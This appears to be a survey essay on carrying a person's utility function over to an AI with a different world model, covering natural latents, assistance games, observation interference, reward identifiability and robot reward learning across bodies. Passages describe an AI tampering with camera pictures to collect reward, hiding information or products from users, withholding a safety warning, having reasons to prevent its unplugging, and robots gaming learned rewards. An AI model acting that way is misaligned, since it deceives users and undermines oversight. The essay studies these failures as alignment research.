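In the exact case, if Λ is natural, then there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree. Two independent quantities can only agree with certainty if both are constant, so B determines Λ. Conversely, suppose Λ is a function of every permitted B. The AI could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so Λ must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, Λ must be a function of X₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

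### Twenty noisy pictures

Suppose two cameras photograph Alice's plant on the same morning, and Alice and the AI each have a model that predicts the pictures. The prior is even, each picture is as reliable as those on Alice's screen, and the errors in different pictures are independent. The plant's condition then satisfies mediation exactly.

If each camera takes only one picture, redundancy fails badly. One picture leaves, on average, 0.60 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the plant. If each camera takes ten pictures, either set alone leaves about 0.016 bits. Calling the plant alive when at least six of the ten pictures are green, and dead otherwise, is right 99.6 percent of the time.

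The approximate version of the theorem limits the uncertainty in Λ given B to at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, here 0 + 0.016 + 0.016 = 0.032 bits. Suppose the AI's model contains a rate of water loss but no plant, and this rate accounts for everything the two sets of pictures have in common. Then the rate must determine almost exactly whether the plant is alive. The AI can also work out which rates correspond to "alive" by using its model to check, for each rate, whether a set of ten pictures would probably contain at least six green ones. Alice's utility of 1 for "alive" then carries over to the rates that meet this condition.

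Wentworth and Lorell's own numerical example has a similar structure. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair. If all biases are equally likely, someone who has seen only the second set of flips has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

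### What the theorem assumes

These conditions don't involve actions, so the AI's six valve-and-screen actions are no obstacle. Alice and the AI may also disagree about any observables other than X₁ and X₂. This is a large improvement over a criterion that requires identical actions and observations. But the two models must still share something. If Alice's model covers only screen pictures and the AI's covers only moisture readings, there is no pair X₁, X₂ to start from, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

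Leaving out actions also creates a problem, because the theorem concerns a single probability distribution and an AI that acts on the greenhouse can change that distribution. Suppose the AI learns to replace the files from both cameras with pictures of its own choosing. The natural latent over the two sets of pictures is then the AI's choice, because that is what they have in common. This latent translates perfectly between the two models but has nothing to do with the plant. A similar problem arises without any tampering if a red lamp makes every leaf look brown to both cameras. Somebody has to make sure that the variable the observables share is the one Alice cares about.

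The assumption that both models give the same probabilities is delicate too. An AI is useful partly because it predicts better than its user, so approximate agreement is the most one can expect. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that this isn't enough, using a counterexample that mixes two distributions in different proportions. To illustrate the idea, suppose two computer files each contain a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the files are identical, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to their being unrelated. The AI has these two probabilities the other way round. The divergence between their predictions is less than 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the size of the files. But Alice's natural latent is the million bits of shared content, while the AI's is a constant that determines none of that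 content, because the AI expects the files to share nothing.

Concepts arguably should behave this way, since one well-chosen experiment can provide 50 bits of evidence, and scientists do sometimes abandon a concept after a single experiment. That is a fair defence of natural latents as a theory of concepts, but it doesn't help with the transfer, which is supposed to work while the AI is still learning things that Alice doesn't know.

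### Too many latents, or none

Where natural latents exist, there may be too many. Robert Adragna, who studied the theory in a research fellowship, points out that a collection of dogs has more natural latents than just "dog". Every subset of the dogs may have its own shared features, and ten dogs have more than a thousand subsets. Adragna asks which of these latents we should expect a capable AI to learn. The translation theorem doesn't answer this, since it takes the pair of observables as given.

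Other things that people value may not be natural latents over any convenient set of variables. Chairs seem to be grouped together because one person can sit on them, which differs from the way a single temperature unifies a gas. A single atom isn't enough to identify a dog, so redundancy can only hold for larger pieces, and someone has to choose how large. The greenhouse needed ten pictures per camera for the same reason. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the literature has too few examples worked out precisely enough to settle such questions. For the transfer, I would claim only that nobody has shown that the variables in a person's utility function are mostly natural latents.

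### The 2026 proof

Wentworth and Lorell originally worked with a weaker redundancy condition. For a stochastic natural latent Λ, once one observable is known, the other must add no information about Λ, but neither observable has to determine Λ. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person in it has goose pimples, and that both change at the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The deterministic latent here would be a coarser variable, whether the room is above or below the temperature at which both change.

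Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner translation guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one also exists. Their August 2025 proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported evidence that the conjecture was true and included a guess that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

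It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, proved the conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X and Y carry about each other once Z is known. The left side adds up the errors of Γ as a deterministic latent, and the bracket adds up the errors of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C was 1,771 in the first proof, and later proofs reduced it to 96. It can't be lower than about 1.95. If the errors in the bracket come to 0.001 bits, the first constant limits the error of Γ only to 1.77 bits, which is useless for a variable like "alive or dead" that contains only one bit. With 96, the limit is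 0.096 bits. The result makes natural latents easier to find, but it still requires the assumption of matching predictions.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) presents a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that deals with many concepts at once. An agent can have a separate latent variable for each group of observables. In a greenhouse, one variable might describe a single plant, another a row of plants that share a water pipe, and another the weather. If two agents both organize their variables as economically as possible, each variable of one agent is a function of the other agent's variables for the same group and for the larger groups that contain it. Agreement on a single natural latent is a special case. The theory suits utility functions that depend on several connected things, but the two agents still need the same observables.

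### When there is no good translation

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, doubts that translation is the right goal. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Suppose people could only think of depression as a hidden condition and wanted to get rid of it, while an AI understood all the links between the phenomena and had no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression has been cured, and it shouldn't fall back on their cruder model either. A search for the best translation would always return something, even if every candidate was poor, and Demski would prefer a method that fails gracefully in such cases.

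Demski's alternative starts from the user's beliefs about the AI. A patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge their depression better than they can, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. In the same way, a user can believe that the AI's estimate of some variable tracks the truth better than their own. Demski wants the AI to pursue the user's values using models that are better in this sense. The estimate has to track the true value as the user conceives of it, because if it only had to agree with the user's estimate, the AI could succeed by deceiving the user.

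This would not require Alice and the AI to share observables, or anyone to write down a map between their states. But Alice would need well-founded beliefs about how the AI's moisture readings and internal variables relate to her plant, and those beliefs are hardest to form when the AI's interface is least like hers.

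## Rewards defined on a world state that both parties share

Most formal models of a person and an AI assistant avoid having to translate between two world models. The modeller writes down one set S of world states, gives each party its own actions, and defines a single reward on S. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) contains a very plain version. It has two action sets A₁ and A₂, a transition function that depends on both parties' actions, and a joint reward

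r : S → ℝ

The domain of r contains no actions or observations, so a state gets the same score whoever brought it about.

### Helping a user whose goal is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early model of this kind for software that helps people with chores such as finding a folder on a computer. Its hidden-goal MDP has a set of states S, a set of possible goals G, a set of user actions A and a separate set of assistant actions A′. The user picks a goal, and then the user and the assistant take turns acting. The reward depends on the state, the goal and the latest action, and is always defined from the user's point of view.

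The assistant sees every state and every user action but not the goal, which it infers using a model of the user's policy under each goal. Suppose a user is equally likely to want folder X or folder Y, and opens the directory "Work" first with probability 0.9 if the goal is X and 0.3 if it is Y. If the user opens "Work" first, the assistant assigns X a probability of 0.75 and can offer a shortcut to it.

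The user's policy need not be good, but the assistant must know or learn it. The assistant must also know the possible goals and the effect of every action in both A and A′. Fern and colleagues initially model users as close to rational, then correct the model as they observe them. In two game-like environments, their assistants substantially reduced human subjects' work.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

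Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watches someone's morning routine can infer that the person likes coffee, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody wants the robot to want coffee. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes the naive result as a robot that washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee. This is again the problem of self-regarding utility, and a shared state solves it. If the state records whether the person has coffee, then rewarding the robot when the person has coffee gives it a reason to make coffee but not to drink it.

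In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot with separate action sets play a game in which both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ stands for the human's preferences, and only the human knows it. Both players see the state and each other's actions and know the prior over θ. Later work calls this and similar models assistance games.

The main difference from Fern and colleagues' model is that the human is also a player and may act in order to teach. In one example, the human acts once, and then the robot does. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

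Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, because one item of each kind is worth 1. But the robot would then infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the human values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, a combined output of 92 staples is worth 92(1 − θ) = 51, the same as 51 items of each kind.

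The different action sets are not a problem here because the notation describes each action by its result. In general, somebody has to supply that description. The definition also allows the reward to depend on the actions themselves, which would bring back the original problem because Alice's reward would need a value for "valve half open", an action she has never had. A reward that depends only on states avoids this.

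*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the framework to a much larger problem, training an assistant for a Minecraft building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. Its model of the human is based on imitation learning, and once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP. The common prior remains a standard assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this assumption lets either player work out what the robot currently believes about the human's objective, and the human's best action depends on that belief.

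In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions. In each round of their game, the human sees a hidden condition and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward. Their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The assistant needs no model of the hidden condition, but it must receive the reward as a number after every round, so, as with AIXI, somebody would have to build the device that measures it.

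### "Plant alive" as the shared state

In the greenhouse, let each state record whether the plant is alive and whether the soil is dry, moist or flooded. The reward is 1 for each day the plant is alive and 0 otherwise. To keep the example small, suppose that a single dry or flooded day kills the plant, and that only one party controls the water on any given day:

| Who acts | Action | Soil | Plant | Reward |
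|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | water | moist | alive | 1 |
| Alice | wait | dry | dead | 0 |
| AI | shut | dry | dead | 0 |
| AI | half | moist | alive | 1 |
| AI | full | flooded | dead | 0 |

Over ten days, the AI earns ten points with the valve half open and none with it fully open, whereas the pullback on histories gave the fully open valve all ten points. Painting the screen earns nothing in itself, because it does not change the plant. The reward is also no longer self-regarding, because the plant's later days still count if someone unplugs the AI after four days. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent the unplugging only if the plant would do worse without it.

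All of this depends on the table, whose author had to know that a fully open valve floods the soil and that flooding kills the plant. When neither party sees the state directly, the model needs another table for the observations. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, include a function

O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A)

which gives the joint probability of the human's and the AI's observations, given the new state and both actions. This is the information that was missing when Alice's prior covered only pictures and the AI's covered only readings. A designer who writes down O has to supply it, for instance by assuming that the two instruments err independently.

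The designer also chooses what S contains. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a robot whose model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, and shows that the robot never stops taking suboptimal actions with positive probability. If the greenhouse model contained only soil, the AI could not learn a reward for a living plant, however much evidence it had about Alice's preferences. If an AI learns its own world model, someone must then find "alive" in that model, which is the matching problem of the previous section. I think of the shared state as a way to solve the transfer problem by hand. It works well where a designer understands the task and both interfaces.

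### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

With a shared reward, the AI no longer earns points just by painting the screen, but it can still have other reasons to paint it. Suppose the valve breaks, so only Alice can water, while the AI can still read the soil and paint the screen. The plant is alive today. The soil is equally likely to be dry, in which case Alice should water, or moist, in which case more water would flood it. The unpainted screen shows a living plant either way, so if the AI leaves the screen alone, Alice makes the right choice half the time, whatever rule she follows.

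Now suppose the AI paints the screen green when the soil is moist and leaves it alone when the soil is dry. A brown picture then means dry soil. If Alice waters when the picture is brown and waits when it is green, she is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. This small improvement is impossible without painting.

Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference. An AI's action interferes if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is at least as informative as another if the human could generate the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the state. Painting is interference because the picture would otherwise help the human distinguish living plants from dead ones.

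In the paper's example, a user asks a computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The AI knows which versions will work with the user's other software. It cannot tell her, but it can remove entries from the list. The best it can do is remove every version that won't work. The user can then take the list at face value and install any version on it.

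The AI interferes here because it has private information and no better way to share it. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies involves no interference if the AI's observations can be worked out from the human's, or if the AI can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They expect the problem to persist even for AIs that can write to their users, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

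Whether the human loses information also depends on what she knows about the AI. A user who knows the AI's rule for removing entries learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere in this sense, even if some of its individual actions do. They also show that a human who knows the AI's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs despite interference, which is why they avoid the word "deception". But that is a lot to know about an AI, and a user without this knowledge could not tell an AI that paints the screen to protect the plant from one that paints it to collect points.

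Two other motives come from the way people make decisions. Suppose a user picks between two machines of the same type on a computing cluster, and the AI will later have to choose a type for her. If she picks whichever machine she likes better, the AI learns nothing about which type she prefers. It can learn more by making one machine look like the other type and watching what she picks. This motive disappears if she can tell the AI her preferences.

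The last motive is human error. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), so people make more mistakes when options are close in value. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0, and at β = 1 earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user sometimes compares 1 with 0 and often chooses wrongly, so the average falls to 3.86. The AI therefore does better to show the summary, even though it knows nothing that the user could not know.

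Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality that the human could see and another that the AI might see. The AI could hide products. When the AI had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. The more the AI knew, the more it gained by hiding products, until hiding them destroyed too much of the human's information. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, in effect making the choice for the human.

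An AI with the user's reward may also withhold a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp and knows, but the operator does not, that a shelf bracket is failing. The grasp is worth −840 on average if the bracket fails and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the probability of a failing bracket at 0.3, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, and she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking would lower the reward by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask. The loss would not occur if the operator understood a question from the robot as a sign of danger, but a shared reward does not create that understanding by itself.

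### Watered soil or a living plant?

So far the AI has known what the reward is about. Suppose instead that it has to infer the reward from watching Alice, who waters every day. Two candidates explain her behaviour. The plant reward gives 1 for a living plant, and the soil reward gives 1 for soil that is not dry:

| State | Plant reward | Soil reward |
|---|---|---|
| dry soil, dead plant | 0 | 0 |
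| moist soil, living plant | 1 | 1 |
| flooded soil, dead plant | 0 | 1 |

The candidates differ only in the flooded state, which Alice's actions never reach, so the AI's odds between them never move from its prior, however long it observes her watering. But the difference matters once the AI has a valve that can open fully, because the soil reward is the same for "half" and "full".

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. For example, the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person does not constrain the reward for transitions that the person can never reach, which is the gap shown in the table.

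Another gap is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards over an infinite history, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For example, suppose R gives 1 for each day the plant survives, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a living plant and 0 for a dead one. A day of survival now gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the day the plant dies gives −10. A daily reward for keeping the plant alive and a single penalty for letting it die therefore lead to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless for the transfer, because the terms cancel whatever actions the agent has.

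The remaining gap, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, is more dangerous. Behaviour depends only on each action's average reward, so shifting reward between possible next states doesn't change behaviour as long as those averages stay the same. Suppose a plant survives a watering with probability 0.9. A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for survival and 9 for death. In a pot where the probability of survival is only 0.8, the averages become 0.8 and 1.8, so the second reward rates this pot higher even though the plant is more likely to die in it.

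*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by these two transformations (redistribution also covers arbitrary changes to impossible transitions). Skalse and colleagues conclude that wherever an action's effects differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits all the old data can have any average value in the new one. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. If the reward depends only on the current state, as r does, redistribution is impossible. The ambiguity between plant and soil still remains, because it comes from a state that Alice never visits.

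Whether new actions cause trouble therefore depends on which states they lead to. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports an experiment with agents that moved up, down, left and right on a grid. A reward learned from these agents also trained new agents whose controls were reversed, or who could move diagonally as well. Policies copied to agents with reversed controls did poorly. The learned reward worked because it scored changes of state, and diagonal moves lead to squares that the old moves could also reach, whereas fully opening a valve leads to a new state.

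Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, conclude that an agent that will act in a new environment needs a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one, since a reward that produced the right behaviour in training may fail when there are new options. Suppose the greenhouse AI gives each of two candidate rewards a probability of one half. The half-open valve is worth 1 under both. The fully open valve is worth 0 under one and 1 under the other, so its expected value is 0.5. Because the AI is uncertain which reward is true, it keeps the valve half open, and the plant survives.

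However, this depends on the scale of the rewards. Alice's behaviour is equally consistent with a soil reward of 1 for moist soil and 3 for flooded soil. Fully opening the valve then has an average reward of 1.5, so the AI drowns the plant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want an agent to learn more about the reward before taking any action that would destroy its ability to pursue one of the candidate rewards. The AI could let Alice use the valve for a week, since a person who wanted the soil as wet as possible would open it fully. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. The AI could also ask Alice to rate outcomes, including ones she has never brought about.

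Alice could also use her waterings as a code, if she and the AI had agreed on one. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation examines a related case in which people use their actions purely to communicate. The best codes allow the robot to learn as well as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot's decoding doesn't match the person's encoding.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe agents in a way that separates the shared outcomes from each agent's options. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for its environment, and a function

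· : A × E → W

which gives the world that results from each combination. The frame is a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and worlds as entries. The environment may include other agents. Here is Alice's frame on a day when she and the AI can both water the plant:

| | Valve shut | Valve half open |
|---|---|---|
| **Water** | alive | drowned |
| **Wait** | dried out | alive |

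The AI's frame is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. A utility on W that gives 1 to "alive" and 0 to "drowned" and "dried out" applies to both frames, although Alice and the AI have no option in common. The definition of a frame has no separate set of observations, but a rule such as "water if the picture is brown" can count as a single option.

If the AI gains the option of opening the valve fully, its frame gets a new row, and someone has to fill in the entries. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the entries are themselves utilities. A driver chooses between a seaside road worth 1, 5 or 7, depending on the weather, and a highway worth 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. The new row is easy to fill in because the example gives her utility for the country road.

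Frames can describe the world in more or less detail. A function p from a detailed set of worlds W to a coarser set V turns every frame over W into a frame over V by applying p to each entry. It also turns a utility function u on V into one on W, defined by u(p(w)). If W describes the greenhouse as a physicist would, and V contains only "alive", "drowned" and "dried out", then p is the kind of bridge rule that Alice's utility function lacks.

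## Robots that learn a task from bodies unlike their own

The designer of an assistance game writes the table of states and effects by hand. That is hard for a kitchen, so roboticists have tried to get robots to learn what a task is by watching someone else do it. Their experiments test a version of the transfer problem, because the demonstrator's limbs and sensors often differ from the robot's.

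Before a robot can copy a demonstration, its positions and movements have to be matched to the demonstrator's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one, so most moments in one performance have no counterpart in the other. Videos also show only the effects of a person's actions, as Verghese and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, and those actions come from a different action space than the robot's.

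According to *X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), mapping human movements directly onto robot movements often fails when the bodies differ a lot. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods trained on human demonstrations sometimes did worse than methods trained on robot data alone.

The common answer is to map both bodies' states into a third set Z, whose members are lists of numbers called features, and to define the reward there:

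f : S_demonstrator → Z, g : S_robot → Z, r : Z → ℝ

The robot's reward in state s is then r(g(s)), the pullback of r along g. Neural networks learn f and g from examples, so nobody has to write them down, but someone still has to choose examples that make the right features stand out.

### Three links and four links

*Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to transfer skills between different bodies, using pairs of simulated robot arms. Two different arms can share a reward that depends on the position of the arm's end. Suppose one arm has three links of length 4, and another has four links of lengths 4, 4, 2 and 2. A reward defined on three joint angles can't score the second arm, which has four. But both arms can put their ends at the point (8, 4) by pointing the first two links right and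 the rest up, so a reward for being close to that point applies to both.

An engineer who knows the link lengths can compute the end's position from the joint angles with trigonometry. Gupta and colleagues wanted a method that also works when the right features are hard to specify. It begins with proxy tasks, easier tasks that both arms have already learned, such as reaching for a target. The method pairs the two arms' states at each time step, assuming that both arms work at about the same pace. The networks f and g then learn to send the two states in each pair to nearly the same features. They could do this perfectly by sending every state to zero, so two further networks, Dec and Dec′, must reconstruct each arm's state from its features. Training minimizes the sum, over all pairs (s, s′), of

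‖f(s) − g(s′)‖ + ‖s − Dec(f(s))‖ + ‖s′ − Dec′(g(s′))‖

The three-link arm then performs a new task, and the four-link arm practises the same task with an extra reward at each time step t:

−α‖f(s_t) − g(s′_t)‖

This is highest when the two arms' features match, and α sets its weight. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign but describes it as an incentive to match.)

The new task was to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. With three proxy tasks to learn from, the four-link arm succeeded almost every time after seven rounds of training. Without the extra reward, it never succeeded in 75 rounds. A network that predicted the four-link arm's state directly from the three-link arm's helped only a little, probably because parts of one arm's state have no equivalent in the other's. The method also worked between an arm with motors in its joints and an arm moved by tendons,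 whose state consists of tendon lengths and speeds.

These results concern learning how to move more than learning which goal to pursue. The researchers had already given the four-link arm a reward for the task itself, based on the distance between the button and a goal mark and defined on the world the robots share. The learned features only helped the arm find the button. Unlike potential shaping, an extra reward based on these features can change which policy is best, and Gupta and colleagues note that it may interfere once the learner is already good. In the tendon experiment, they reduced its weight as training went on.

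### Learning what progress looks like

XIRL learns the goal as well. Its training data are videos of several bodies completing the same task, with no record of their actions and no labels saying which frames match. A network φ turns each frame into features. To train it, Zakka and colleagues take frame t of one video, find the frames in a second video with the most similar features, and then search from there back to the first video. If the round trip ends on average at frame μ, the loss is

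(μ − t)²

Round trips succeed when φ gives similar features to moments at the same stage of the task, regardless of which body performs it. The features therefore come to track progress through the task, which is roughly a natural latent of the videos.

Let g now stand for the average features of all the videos' last frames. The reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ is a scaling constant. A robot earns more as its camera picture comes to resemble a finished task, and the formula doesn't mention its actions.

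Zakka and colleagues tested this in a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three blocks into a zone. The agent could be a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two movable arms. Each body had 1,000 successful demonstrations, and the gripper's lasted more than twice as long on average as the long stick's. The researchers trained φ on three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth, repeating this so that each body was left out once. Their learning curves show that the unseen bodies learned considerably faster than with rewards from other learned features, including a version of Gupta and colleagues' method, which assumes equal pace and so fits these bodies badly. The unseen bodies also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, which does not reward approaching a block.

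In another test, XIRL trained φ on real videos of people and used the resulting reward to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck. It did not train a policy on a real robot. One weakness of the reward was that an arm that hit a drawer instead of opening it still earned partial credit for moving towards it.

### Rewarding the object's motion

Verghese and Atkeson trained a real robot arm with a reward learned from videos of people doing housework. Their model looks at a picture and predicts how points on the relevant objects would move next if a person were doing the task. The robot's reward at each step is the sum, over these points, of

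max(cos θ, 0)

where θ is the angle between the predicted and the observed motion. A point that moves exactly as predicted adds 1, one that moves 45 degrees off course adds about 0.71, and one that moves backwards adds nothing. The person's hands and the robot's gripper do not appear in the formula.

The robot started with a policy learned from ten demonstrations on its own body, then practised for 100 attempts, which took an hour or slightly more. Verghese and Atkeson compared their reward with VIP, an earlier reward learned from human video that, like XIRL's, measures how close the current picture is to a goal picture in a space of learned features. The average success rates over three training runs were:

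| Task | Before practice | Motion reward | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practising with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In the cloth task, one reason was that VIP rewarded the position of the arm instead of the condition of the cloth. The goal picture showed the arm above the two stacked corners of the folded cloth, and in one run the robot learned to skip picking up the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite one and stop there. In the microwave task, VIP gave some reward to an attempt in which the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway, while the motion reward gave none because the door had not moved.

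Three runs per task is a small sample, and the motion model needs separate training for each task, whereas VIP is a general model. But other researchers have also based rewards on object motion. Dan and colleagues reconstruct a video of a person as a simulation and reward a simulated robot for moving the objects as the person did. *GenFlowRL* (2025) derives a similar reward from videos of human hands, and this reward rose steadily as a real arm carried out four tasks. The arm's movements were planned in advance, so the test did not show that the arm could learn from the reward.

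Defining a task by how objects move mostly removes the correspondence problem, because a cloth folds the same way whoever folds it. However, someone must name the relevant objects, and the goal must consist in moving them. This rules out goals like keeping Alice's plant alive, since the plant hardly moves whether it is alive or dead.

### Translating one body's pictures into another's

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, keep a reward defined on the expert's pictures and translate the learner's pictures into them. This is a learned version of the map ω from the AI's observations to the user's. One network T redraws each of the learner's frames as if the expert's body were in it. A second network, trained on videos of the expert, gives the probability p of the next frame after the 16 before it. The reward is

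r_t = ln p(T(o_t) | T(o_{t−16}), …, T(o_{t−1}))

so the learner earns more when its translated video looks like something the expert would do.

In simulation, Yang and colleagues changed the learner's colour in eight tasks and gave it a thicker body in three. Their method beat the alternatives on most of these tasks. Without translation, the same kind of reward did reasonably well when the colour changed but collapsed when the body changed. Translation quality mattered most in tasks that need precision. A slightly worse translation did no harm in some running tasks but ruined pole balancing. On a real arm, the researchers checked only that the reward rose and fell with the true one.

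T is trained on pictures of both bodies moving at random, without labels showing which frames match. The training objective makes the translated pictures look like the expert's as a group while keeping each one close to the original. I think much of the method's success depends on the second requirement. If the poles lean left and right equally often, a translation that swaps left and right matches the group just as well, as in de Blanc's symmetric corridor, and only the second requirement rules it out. Keeping pictures close to the originals works for two poles of different thickness, but it would not help with soil-moisture numbers and pictures of a plant, which have no resemblance that could guide a translation.

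### One reward model for many robots

Since 2025, much of the work has moved to large vision-language models, which take in video and text and can score any task someone describes in words. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. It learns to estimate a task's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and to pick which of two recordings shows the task done better. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, for which progress is hard to define.

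Liang and colleagues tested their model on recordings from six bodies, counting human hands, three of which were absent from the training data. They measured how well the model's scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true order and 0 is no better than chance. Their model scored 0.64, and the better of two models from *RoboReward* (2026) scored 0.50. If there were no ties, this would mean they ordered 82 and 75 percent of pairs correctly, respectively.

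The reward also worked for training. On a real arm, about 45 minutes of practice raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent using the older reward model, which often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. On a type of arm that was not in the training data, policies trained with the new reward on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a new body, at least for an arm handling objects in view of a camera.

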